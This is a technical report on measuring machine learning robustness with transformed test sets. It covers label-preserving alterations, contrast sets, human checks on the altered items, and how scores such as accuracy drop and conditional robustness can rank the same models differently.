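# Robustness measured as accuracy on transformed test sets, and how it differs from accuracy on the original data

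## What a test score covers and why a second score is taken

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules somebody wrote. An image classifier, for example, takes in a photograph and returns a label such as "school bus", while a language model takes in text, such as an exam question, and returns text. Developers adjust the model until it does well on a large set of examples, called the training set. Because a model can do this by memorising the examples, developers then test it on a separate set that was kept out of training, called the test set. The model's accuracy is the share of test set items it answers correctly.

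The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the split between training and test sets as the one trick the whole field depends on. Model builders may do anything they like with the training set, and their models are ranked by their results on the test set. A benchmark is a public test set with an agreed scoring method.

### What test accuracy estimates

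MNIST, one of the oldest benchmarks still in use, is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The best methods now get about 99.87% of its test images right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains what such a score supports. Suppose the test items are drawn at random from a larger population, such as all the digit images that the same collection procedure might have produced. Test accuracy then estimates the model's accuracy over that whole population, which nobody can observe, much as a poll of a thousand voters estimates the views of the electorate. Let f(x) be the model's answer to item x and y the correct answer. Test accuracy is the share of test items for which f(x) = y, and it estimates the probability that f(X) = Y for a new pair (X, Y) from the same population.

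The estimate is good under three conditions. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. There must also be enough of them to keep the margin of error small. A model that answers 80% of 1,000 items correctly has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 items the margin shrinks to about 0.8.

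Independence is harder to guarantee than size. A test loses it when test items leak into the training data, and may lose it gradually when researchers spend years picking models by their score on the same test. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, looked for this gradual loss in SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages in which the answer is always a stretch of the passage. They repeated the original procedure to build a new test set, again from Wikipedia, and ran more than 100 models from the public leaderboard on it. The usual SQuAD score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Old and new scores differed by 1.5 points on average, so four years of heavy reuse had reduced the test's independence very little.

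That reassurance applies only to Wikipedia. Any claim that goes beyond the sampled population, such as that a model "can read" or will cope with customer reviews, needs further assumptions about how the test relates to the wider task. Freiesleben and Zezulka express this logically: the measurement implies the claim only together with those assumptions. The assumptions then need evidence of their own.

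### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) sort these shifts by where the new data come from. A shift is synthetic if someone made the data by altering existing items, and natural if the data are new and unaltered.

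ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test of image classifiers. Adding computer-generated fog to its test photographs produces a synthetic shift. Testing on ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows objects in a variety of scenes, produces a natural shift, because its photographs are unaltered and differ from ImageNet's in ways that nobody can write down as a formula.

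In text, a synthetic shift can be as small as a typo. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took tweets addressed to airlines and swapped two neighbouring letters, so that "thanks" became "thakns", or replaced one place name with another. Neither change should affect whether a tweet is positive or negative, but changing the place name changed the prediction of Google's commercial sentiment model in 20.8% of cases.

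To test models on a natural shift in text, Miller and colleagues used the SQuAD procedure to build three more test sets from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. Average F1 fell by 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points. Such a gap can have three causes: the old score may be too high because researchers tuned their models against that test, the change of source may affect performance, or the new sample may be easier or harder by chance. The fresh Wikipedia set had already shown that the first effect is small, and chance accounts for a point or less on samples of this size. Nearly all of the fall on Reddit and Amazon must therefore come from the change of source. The new questions were not much harder for people. When the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500, their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points.

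Natural test sets give more direct evidence about performance in use, but they are expensive. Each of the three required paid workers to write and answer roughly 10,000 questions. A synthetic shift requires a script, which anyone can rerun on any test set. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites this low cost as an attraction and notes that researchers often use the synthetic score in place of the natural one.

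### Scoring each item twice

Another advantage of synthetic shifts is that every altered item has an original. An evaluator can run the model on the original test set, apply a transformation (an automatic rule that turns a test item into a new version of it), and run the model again on the altered versions. The model's original accuracy is the share of unaltered items it gets right, and its transformed accuracy is the share of altered versions it gets right.

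Speech researchers adopted this approach early. *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends* (Hirsch, 2001) sets out a protocol for testing speech recognition over mobile telephones. It uses 330 recorded utterances by eight speakers, most of them reading from the Wall Street Journal. Software makes six more copies of the set and adds a different kind of background noise to each: car, crowd, restaurant, street, airport or train station. A recogniser therefore gets seven scores on the same 330 utterances. A second microphone recorded the same speech simultaneously, and its recordings are processed the same way, which brings the total to fourteen scores.

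The speaker, the words and the correct transcript are identical in all fourteen sets, so they can't explain a difference in score. If the recogniser had been tested on 330 new utterances from a real street, a lower score might have come from rarer words or stronger accents, and there would have been no way to separate their effect from that of the traffic. Using the same utterances in every set also makes the difference between two scores depend less on sampling luck, since an easy draw of items raises both.

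The same holds for a language model given a reworded maths problem, where the phrasing changes but the topic, numbers and answer stay the same. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) covers six families of change, including paraphrase, typing errors, altered layout and irrelevant padding, and in each, stable behaviour means giving the "same answer". Difficulty also stays mostly the same, although thick fog can hide the object in a photograph and long padding makes a problem more work for any reader.

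In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 alterations to the MNIST test images and checked by eye that the digits remained legible. A simple classifier trained only on clean digits got 99.22% of the originals right and averaged 90.7% over the 15 altered copies. (Mu and Gilmer print 91.21%, but that average counts the unaltered set as a sixteenth copy.) The accuracy drop, original minus transformed, is therefore about 8.5 percentage points. Both scores use the same digits, so unusually bad handwriting in the test cannot explain the drop. The results varied widely by alteration. Simulated electronic noise lowered accuracy by about one point, while moving the digit within the frame lowered it to 56.33%.

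Each item in the transformed set is an altered copy of an original item. This makes the comparison clean, but it also leaves the transformed set with every gap in the original. A SQuAD question with a typing error in it is still a question about a Wikipedia passage, and a foggy version of ImageNet still lacks whatever scenes ImageNet lacks.

### Three things called robustness

"Robustness" covers several measurements. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, applies the term to failures on blurred or discoloured images, images doctored by an attacker, and entirely new photographs.

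Testers choose ordinary alterations, such as blur, noise and typing errors, without regard to the model under test, and the score is an average. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) similarly defines corruption robustness as expected accuracy over a range of alterations, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world.

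Adversarial robustness is a model's accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered with small changes, often too faint for a person to notice, chosen to do that model the most damage. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit for altering text, offers both transformations and attacks. Its transformations don't depend on the model, so one altered test set works for every model, while its attacks need the model's prediction scores to find a change that flips the answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich complain that attacks had become such a popular topic that many papers used "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness.

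A score for resistance to attacks is poor evidence of how well a classifier handles ordinary alterations, and the reverse is also true. Mu and Gilmer also tested three digit classifiers that had been trained to withstand attacks. All three scored above 98% on clean digits, but on the altered benchmark they made between 2.1 and 2.4 times as many errors as the simple classifier. A change in brightness alone lowered one model's accuracy from 98.40% to 44.64%. Earlier work offers a likely reason. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and that model had learned to cut pixel values off at the midpoint, which cancels tiny attacks but doesn't help when the whole image gets lighter. Attack training does not always have this effect, as other researchers had found that it helped on corrupted colour photographs.

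Newly collected data involves natural shift, so its items are not paired with items in the original test set, and the evaluator has to compare averages over different items. Taori and colleagues reduce the mismatch by limiting ImageNet to the classes it shares with the new collection. This makes the two accuracies comparable, although the photographs still differ.

The rest of this report is about transformed accuracy, which measures a model's average performance under ordinary alterations to the test data. Attacks are relevant mainly as a contrast. Performance on new data is very relevant, because it is usually what readers of a transformed score want to know.

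### From noisy speech to language models

The practice began with a commercial problem. Speech recognisers worked almost perfectly in the laboratory, but *Speech Recognition in Noisy Environments* (Gong and Treurniet, 1993) reported that one with 100% accuracy on clean speech could typically drop to 30% in a car at 90 kilometres an hour. Gong and Treurniet blamed the mismatch between training and use more than the noise itself, since a system trained on noisy speech usually did poorly even in quieter surroundings. Hirsch's protocol followed in 2001. Image research got its standard version in 2019 with Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five strengths to ImageNet's validation photographs. Toolkits for text came next, with CheckList by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020 and TextFlint in 2021. TextFlint has 20 general and 60 task-specific transformations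 and saves each altered item beside its original. Many suites for language models have appeared since. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies meaning-preserving changes to the prompts of existing public benchmarks, and *LANTERN* (2026) combines typing errors with altered answer choices and varied instructions. Most research groups wrote their own versions of the same alterations, and small differences between those versions made their results hard to compare. *perturber* (2026) addresses this with a fixed catalogue of 68 alterations in 11 families. It supplies only the altered text and does not compute a score.

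A shared catalogue identifies which transformation produced a score, but three questions about the score remain. What does transformed accuracy measure, given that it depends on which alterations someone chose and how strong they made them? How does it relate to original accuracy, since a model that gets more of the originals right will tend to get more of the altered versions right too? And how much can we infer from it about new data that weren't generated by altering existing data?

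## Which alterations leave the right answer unchanged

Most evaluators grade an altered item against the original item's answer, assuming that the alteration has not changed the correct answer. When that assumption is wrong, they mark right answers as errors and some wrong answers as correct.

Let O(x) be the answer that competent people would give to item x. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call O a labelling oracle and give it a "garbage" value for inputs that nobody could sensibly label. A transformation T is label-preserving on x if O(T(x)) = O(x). Grading also works under a weaker condition, O(T(x)) = g(O(x)), where g is a rule the evaluator knows beforehand. For example, if the evaluator shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question whose answer was B, the correct letter becomes whichever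 letter that option now has. If O(T(x)) is garbage, the item has no correct answer and does not belong in the test.

Whether an alteration leaves the right answer unchanged also depends on the task. Swapping a place name doesn't affect the right answer for the airline tweets, but it would for a question about a country's capital. Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training*, give a rotated picture of a cat as their example of label preservation. Rotation can, however, change the correct label for some handwritten digits.

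### Tests that expect the same answer and tests that expect a change

Ribeiro and colleagues built both conditions into CheckList. They took the idea from metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes as it should.

A CheckList invariance test applies a label-preserving alteration and counts a failure if the prediction changes. A directional expectation test applies an alteration with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet at an airline should not make its sentiment more positive. With a tolerance of 0.1 on the model's score, Google's commercial sentiment model failed 34.6% of these tests and Microsoft's failed 0.8%.

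Replacing a name can either preserve the right answer or change it. One of the tasks in CheckList is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. If the tester replaces Hillary Clinton with Nicole Perez in both questions, the answer should stay the same. If the tester replaces a name in only one of them, the questions concern different people and the answer must be "not duplicates". BERT, a widely used language model at the time, failed 11.8% of the tests that changed both questions and 35.1% of those that changed only one, a larger weakness that invariance tests alone would not have revealed.

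Neither type needs labelled data, because each compares two predictions with each other. For the same reason, a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer both times. A model that called every tweet neutral would pass every invariance test. CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, which use short new examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor," instead of altering existing ones.

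### The main families of alteration

Image transformations mostly imitate bad conditions, such as sensor noise, blur, fog or low light, and most of them come at graded strengths. Scores on ImageNet-C measure robustness only if the object stays recognisable at all five strengths. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, chose alterations to match what a car's camera would meet. They applied noise, blur, rotation, uneven brightness and stickers to a test set of 12,630 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They also mirrored images, but only of signs that stay in the same class when mirrored, because a mirrored "keep right" arrow means "keep left".

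For text, the smallest alterations are typing errors, stray spaces and split or merged words. Synonym replacement changes whole words, and paraphrase can change the whole sentence. One paraphrase in the *perturber* catalogue changes "quick" to "swift" and "jumps" to "leaps" in a sentence about a brown fox. A simple script can produce typing errors, but sixteen of the tool's rewrites, including paraphrases, need a language model.

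Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question moves the correct answer to a known letter. Options that refer to other options, such as "both A and C", are exceptions because shuffling changes their meaning.

Two pieces of code are equivalent if they behave identically on every input. Renaming a variable throughout a program preserves equivalence, as does replacing one kind of loop with another that does the same work. The perturber catalogue includes similar rewrites of JSON Schema, a format for specifying which data files a program will accept. Reordering the required fields changes the text of the specification but not which files are accepted. Alterations designed for prose are riskier in code, because a stray space that a reader would overlook can stop a program from running. When *Brittlebench* split words in programming tasks, models copied the broken words into their code and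 the code failed.

Board games allow exact transformations. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, use life-and-death problems from the game of Go, in which the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. Rotating or reflecting the board leaves the tactics the same, as does exchanging black and white along with the side to move. The solution moves with the board, so a correct move at P15 becomes E5 after a half turn. Bai and colleagues measure consistency by mapping a model's answer back to the original coordinates and comparing it with its first answer. The two matched in 60.0% of cases after a half turn, 64.4% after a horizontal reflection and 77.8% after a colour exchange. These figures come from ten problems per model. The models also got only 26.7% of the original problems right with four options, where chance is 25%, so much of the inconsistency may come from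 guessing.

### When the answer changes and the key does not

A 6 turned upside down is a 9. The ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, so if an evaluator rotated every test image by 180 degrees and kept the old labels, a classifier that read every image correctly would be marked wrong on the 6s and 9s and score about 80%. The 20-point drop would look like fragility, but the outdated labels would have caused it. A classifier that misread upside-down 6s as 6s would score higher.

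If the alterations change the correct answer for a share v of the items but the key still has the old answers, a model that answers every item correctly scores 1 − v. When v is 5%, its accuracy drops by five points, about the average drop *Brittlebench* reports for several models.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) limited rotation to 30 degrees and shifts to about a tenth of the image's width, so that the altered images still looked like the originals. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image and counted it as correct only if the classifier got all 775 versions right. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 99% to 26%. The classifier's mistakes were real errors, since a digit tilted by 30 degrees is still the same digit.

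Thick enough fog hides the object in an image without turning it into a different one. The oracle's value then becomes garbage, but the evaluator still marks every answer against the original image's label. How much fog this takes varies between images, because fog that only softens a bus in the foreground can hide a distant bird. A transformation that is valid at strength two may therefore be invalid at strength five, so the evaluator has to check each strength separately.

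Deleting short common words from a question is usually harmless, because a reader can supply a missing "the". But deleting "not" from "Which of these is not a mammal?" reverses which options are correct. The word-dropping rule in perturber leaves negations, question words and logical words in place. It is hard to list every word that must be kept. *Brittlebench* found that deleting "of" or "to" could make a relation between two quantities ambiguous, and that splitting a phrase such as "greater than" could change a question's logic.

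Replacing words with synonyms is even less reliable. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) examined four widely used substitution methods and found that a large fraction of their replacements were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. One cause is how the methods used WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms. They ignored which sense of a word the sentence used, so they might replace "bank" with a word for a financial institution in a sentence about a river.

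Other methods use a language model to find replacement words that fit the context. A word can fit and still reverse the meaning, as when "awful" replaces "delicious" in "The food was delicious". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that, for each of several published attacks, crowd workers tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding sentence.

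Attacks make the problem worse because they search for replacements that flip the model's answer. If a replacement reverses the meaning of a review, a good model will change its answer, and the attack will count as a success. A measurement in *Double Perturbation* (2021) fits this. An attack edited test sentences slightly until a single synonym swap changed the model's prediction. For 100 successful attacks, people labelled the sentiment before and after the swap, in both the original and the edited sentences. Their label stayed the same in 85% of the original sentences and 71% of the edited ones. Ordinary transformations don't select for failure in this way, but even in the original sentences the swap changed people's label about 15% of the time, although some of those changes may be inconsistent labelling.

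### When a model keeps an answer it should change

An evaluator who rewards stable answers may also reward a model for ignoring changes that alter the correct answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines this fault as treating two inputs as the same when their correct answers differ.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for excessive invariance in digit classifiers that others had designed to resist attacks. Their algorithm takes a digit, finds the most similar training image of a different digit, and copies over just enough of the difference to change which digit a person sees. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people then labelled both altered and untouched digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

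One of the classifiers was mathematically proven to keep giving the original label for at least 87% of test digits, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Tramèr and colleagues made 100 altered digits within that limit. The classifier's answers matched the original labels on 96% of them but matched the labels people gave the altered digits on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time, about what guessing among ten digits would give. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the same answer across a range of images whose right answers differ.

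On MNIST digits where changing a few pixels had made people see a different number, a classifier with no special defence agreed with people's new reading 80% of the time. Three classifiers whose defences were meant to cover such changes agreed between 38% and 58% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because no other image task had classifiers with comparable resistance to attack, so the size of the effect on other tasks is uncertain.

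Contrast sets test for the same fault without an attack. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits by hand to items from existing test sets, usually so that the correct answer changed. The edited versions of an item form its contrast set. A model is consistent on the set if it answers the original and every edited version correctly.

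One of Gardner and colleagues' ten datasets concerns grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". Experts changed the ending to "with great urgency", which made the phrase belong to "demanded". A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, attached 64.7% of such phrases correctly in the originals and 46.0% in the edited versions. It got both versions right in only 17.3% of the 150 pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser had a fixed preference for one attachment and almost never changed it in response to the rest of the phrase. The parser would have scored as very stable on an invariance test.

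Across the ten datasets, models scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. Most edits took an expert one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues considered them hard to automate, since a program that can reliably change an item to have a new correct answer usually has to be able to do the task already. They also point out that these tests can show that a model is wrong somewhere near the original item, but not that it is right everywhere nearby, because no set of edits is complete. The same limit applies to label-preserving tests.

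### Checking that the answer survived

Tramèr and colleagues show that such checks are necessary even when the size of an alteration is capped. Replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can change the pixels by the same total amount as noise too faint to notice. A better measure of distance would have to place every item closer to items with the same answer than to items with a different one. Anyone who had such a measure could always label a new item correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so designing the measure is as hard as solving the task perfectly.

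Where a task has formal rules, a mechanical check can confirm that an alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. Bai and colleagues audited 300 Go problems to confirm that each altered board had valid coordinates and that the solution was among the altered answer options. Every rotation, reflection and colour exchange they tested passed. Because some problems have more than one correct first move, five Go players, with help from a Go program, also reviewed the options for 300 problems to make sure that no option marked wrong was a second solution.

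For ordinary language, evaluators ask people to judge whether an alteration preserves the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns against asking whether two sentences are similar, since people may say yes to sentences that differ by only a few words but mean different things. It recommends asking people how much they agree that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and accepting the alteration only if the average rating is at least 4.

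*Brittlebench* tested only whether the altered question still had the same correct answer and all the information needed to reach it. It concentrated on typing errors, deleted common words, merged words and split words, the four alterations most likely to do damage. Three experts judged 35 items for each combination of alteration and benchmark. GPT-5 judged 100 per combination, or 2,400 in all, and found five failures, which is the source of the headline figure that 99.8% of cases kept all crucial information.

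GPT-5's labels aren't reliable enough to support a figure as precise as 99.8%. GPT-5 and the experts disagreed on 6.0% of the items they both labelled, almost thirty times the rate at which GPT-5 found failures. If every disagreement were a failure that GPT-5 had missed, about 94% of the altered items would be valid. The true share is probably higher, since the experts agreed with one another only 89.2% of the time and some of the disagreements must be human errors. The check supports the claim that the great majority of these items are valid, but it can't distinguish 99.8% from, say, 97%. It also covered only six of the suite's eight benchmarks.

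The fidelity tests for *perturber* gave much lower numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model, compared 313 pairs of original and altered texts. It judged that, on average, 67% of the alterations meant to preserve meaning did so. Changes of layout, padding and conventions such as quotation marks scored 100%, while word-level changes scored 74%. A control group of alterations that deliberately changed the content scored 15%, so the judge could tell the two groups apart. The tests also exposed two defects in the catalogue's software, which its developer then fixed.

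Part of the gap between 67% and 99.8% arises because the two figures measure different things. Adding a persona or an emotional plea to a question changes the message, and the perturber judge often marked it down for that, but the correct answer stays the same. A test set with an answer key needs only the answer to stay the same, so the *Brittlebench* measure is more relevant. The perturber figures are also rough, because they come from only six source texts and a fallible judge. For example, Llama accepted a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent to "What is the capital of France".

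### An unchanged answer can be harder to find

An alteration can pass all these checks and still make an item harder, for people as well as models. By default, the typing-error alteration in *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of being changed, so even a reader who can work out the question needs more effort to do so. New numbers in a maths problem, as in the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, leave the method unchanged but can make the arithmetic longer. If people's scores also fall on the altered items, part of the model's accuracy drop comes from the added difficulty.

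Human scores on altered items are rare, but Gardner and colleagues collected some for four of their contrast sets. Team members answered at least 100 original items per dataset and an edited version of each, and nobody answered items they had edited. The table compares their scores with those of a strong model from the time.

| Dataset and task | People, original | People, edited | People's drop | Model, original | Model, edited | Model's drop |
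|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 |
| ROPES: apply a passage to a new situation | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 |
| Quoref: who or what does a passage refer to? | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 |

Human scores barely fell on film reviews, so added difficulty explains very little of the model's drop there. On Quoref, human scores fell 6.8 points and the model's fell 15.1, so harder questions could account for nearly half of the model's drop. With samples this small, chance could also produce a human difference of several points. Subtracting the human drop from the model's is a rough correction, because an edit that lowers human scores only slightly may still add a step that a weaker reader finds hard.

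Most of these edits changed the correct answer, so the human scores do not apply to typing errors or fog. To measure how much difficulty those alterations add, people would have to answer clean and altered versions of the same items. The *Brittlebench* experts judged whether a misspelt question was still answerable, but an answerable question can still be harder to answer correctly than the clean version.

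## Ways to compute a robustness score from paired results

Running a model on a test set and on a transformed copy of it gives two results per item. Researchers combine these pairs into a robustness score in several ways, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose each item has one altered version and every answer is either right or wrong. Each item then falls into one of four groups.

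| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | Kept (R) | Lost (L) |
| **Original wrong** | Gained (G) | Missed (W) |

Let the letters stand for the number of items in each group, and let N be the total. Original accuracy is (R + L)/N and transformed accuracy is (R + G)/N. The kept items count towards both, so they cancel when the evaluator subtracts one accuracy from the other:

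accuracy drop = (L − G)/N

A model that scores 80% on 1,000 original items and 75% on the altered versions may have lost 50 right answers and gained none, in which case it kept 750 of its original 800, or 94%. It may instead have lost 250 and gained 200, in which case it kept 550, or 69%. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two accuracies, so evaluators need to record the result for each item.

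### Two models, two rankings

Models A and B take the same test of 1,000 items.

| | Kept | Lost | Gained | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Model B | 750 | 150 | 10 | 90 |

From these counts an evaluator can compute all the common scores.

| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | (R + L)/N | 80% | 90% | B |
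| Transformed accuracy | (R + G)/N | 75% | 76% | B |
| Accuracy drop | (L − G)/N | 5 points | 14 points | A |
| Relative drop | (L − G)/(R + L) | 6.25% | 15.6% | A |
| Conditional robustness | R/(R + L) | 87.5% | 83.3% | A |
| Worst-case accuracy | R/N | 70% | 75% | B |

The relative drop is the fall in accuracy from the original to the transformed test set, divided by the original accuracy. Conditional robustness is the share of items the model answered correctly in their original form that it also answers correctly after the transformation. Worst-case accuracy is the share of all items for which the model answers both versions correctly.

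B starts with more right answers than A and loses more of them, but still ends up with slightly more. B therefore does better on scores that count right answers out of all 1,000 items, while A does better on scores that measure losses from each model's original accuracy.

On these figures, B is the better choice for practical use. If a share p of the inputs are altered, A's expected accuracy is 80 − 5p and B's is 90 − 14p, so B is ahead for every p from 0 to 1. Its lead shrinks from ten points to one as p rises, and a one-point lead on 1,000 items could easily be chance. A's smaller drop might matter if the inputs were altered more heavily than the test items, since B's accuracy could then fall below A's, but that is a guess because the test didn't include heavier alterations.

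Worst-case accuracy equals original accuracy multiplied by conditional robustness. For A that is 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70, and for B it is 0.90 × 0.833 = 0.75. A less stable model can therefore have higher worst-case accuracy because it gets more of the originals right.

A less obvious weakness of conditional robustness is that each model is scored on a different set of items. B's 900 right answers probably include hard items that A got wrong, and right answers on hard items may be more likely to become wrong after the transformation. Suppose B originally got all of A's 800 items right plus 100 others, and then loses 90 of the 800 and 60 of the 100. B keeps 710 of the 800 shared items, or 88.75%, which is higher than A's 87.5%. Comparing the models only on items that both originally got right removes this problem but leaves fewer items to compare.

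Several of these scores go by other names. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), which tests diffusion language models on noisy text, calls the relative drop the Robustness Degradation Index. It computes the index at several noise levels and adds the results into one figure, weighting them by the spacing between levels. That figure depends on both the range of noise and the model, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same noise levels. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) reports an attack success rate, L/(R + L), which is one minus conditional robustness.

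The attack success rate and the relative drop are easy to confuse because both divide by the number of originally correct answers. For A, the attack success rate is 12.5% and the relative drop is 6.25%. They differ because the 50 gained items offset half of A's losses in the relative drop but don't affect the attack success rate.

### When accuracy rises and right answers still break

Gained items can outnumber lost ones. An example comes from hardware design, where engineers describe a circuit in code and add assertions, which are formal statements of how the circuit must behave. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026) tested two open language models on 40 such circuit descriptions containing 295 assignments, places where the code sets a signal to some value under some condition. For each assignment, the models had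 to write an assertion with the exact condition. For example, if the code does one thing when a is true and otherwise does another when b is true, the condition for the second action is "not a, and b".

Aditi altered the descriptions in three ways that leave the circuit's behaviour unchanged: reversing the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", replacing names such as "valid" with neutral ones such as "id_000", and adding redundant parentheses. A scoring program translated the neutral names back and checked whether each condition was logically equivalent to the correct one, so models were not penalised for phrasing a condition differently. Both models ran without random sampling, so differences in results between the original and altered versions came from the altered text rather than chance variation between runs.

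| Model | Alteration | Original accuracy | Transformed accuracy | Lost | Gained | Conditional robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Reordering | 70.0% | 67.1% | 19 | 11 | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | New names | 69.8% | 68.8% | 21 | 18 | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Parentheses | 69.8% | 58.6% | 45 | 12 | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Reordering | 53.2% | 58.2% | 24 | 38 | 83.9% |
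| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | New names | 53.9% | 63.7% | 31 | 60 | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Parentheses | 53.9% | 49.8% | 43 | 31 | 73.0% |

When only the names changed, DeepSeek's right answers rose from 159 to 188. It gained 60 and lost 31, or nearly a fifth of the assertions it had originally written correctly. It got both versions right for 128 assignments, so its worst-case accuracy was 43.4%, well below its accuracy on either version. Qwen's accuracy dropped by only one point with new names, even though 39 of its 295 answers changed between right and wrong.

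The relative drop for DeepSeek with new names is −18%, which is outside the range of 0 to 1 that *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* gives for the same formula. That range holds only if alterations never raise accuracy.

DeepSeek's 9.8-point improvement has a 95% interval from −2.5 to +21.6, so it might not appear with a different 40 programs. The share of right answers lost is 19.5%, with an interval from 8.8% to 30.6%. Aditi calculated these intervals by resampling whole programs, because assignments in one program share a single model response, and they are wide because there are only 40 programs. Aditi read 30 of the lost answers across the six conditions and found no scoring mistakes, although two broke the required format instead of getting the logic wrong.

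Aditi thinks it plausible that neutral names removed misleading hints from some programs and useful hints from others, which would explain why there were both gains and losses. Someone who relied on DeepSeek's assertions for a working design would care about the 31 that broke, but the rise in accuracy doesn't show them. Reporting losses and gains separately does. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) does this for code models, counting the outputs that got better after an alteration separately from those that got worse.

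### Models with little to lose

A useless model can do very well on several of these scores, as it can on invariance tests. For example, a model might always answer B on a four-option multiple-choice test whose correct answers are evenly spread across the letters. If the alteration rewords the questions and leaves the options unchanged, the model scores 25% on both versions. Its accuracy drop is zero, its conditional robustness is 100%, and its flip rate, the share of items on which its answer changes, is zero. All three are better than the scores of both models in the worked example. Only its transformed accuracy and worst-case accuracy, both 25%, show that it is useless.

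If the options were shuffled, only some of the scores would reveal that this model always answers B. The model would be right on both versions only when the correct option was B both times, which is one item in sixteen. Its conditional robustness would fall to 25%, while its accuracy drop would stay at zero. A model that guessed at random would also have an expected accuracy drop of zero.

Real models are rarely this bad, but a weak one has the same advantage to a lesser degree. A model that scores 30% on a four-option test is only five points above guessing. If rewording the questions lowers its score to 25%, it drops five points, the same as A in the worked example, but it has lost its entire margin over guessing. If A's test also had four options, A would have fallen from 55 points above guessing to 50, losing about 9% of its margin. Subtracting the guessing rate before calculating the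 percentage loss makes the two results comparable, provided that rate is known.

### Corruption error on ImageNet-C

The best-known formulas for image classifiers also depend on how much accuracy a model has to lose. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined two scores for ImageNet-C, with its 15 corruptions at five strengths. Both use error rates, so lower is better. Let E(f, c, s) be the share of photographs that classifier f gets wrong under corruption c at strength s. The corruption error is

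CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, divides a classifier's error on each of 15 corruptions by the error of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, on the same corruption. It then averages the ratios and expresses the result as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. The division keeps hard corruptions from dominating the average. AlexNet gets 56.5% of photographs wrong when the brightness changes and 92.3% wrong under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels into random colours.

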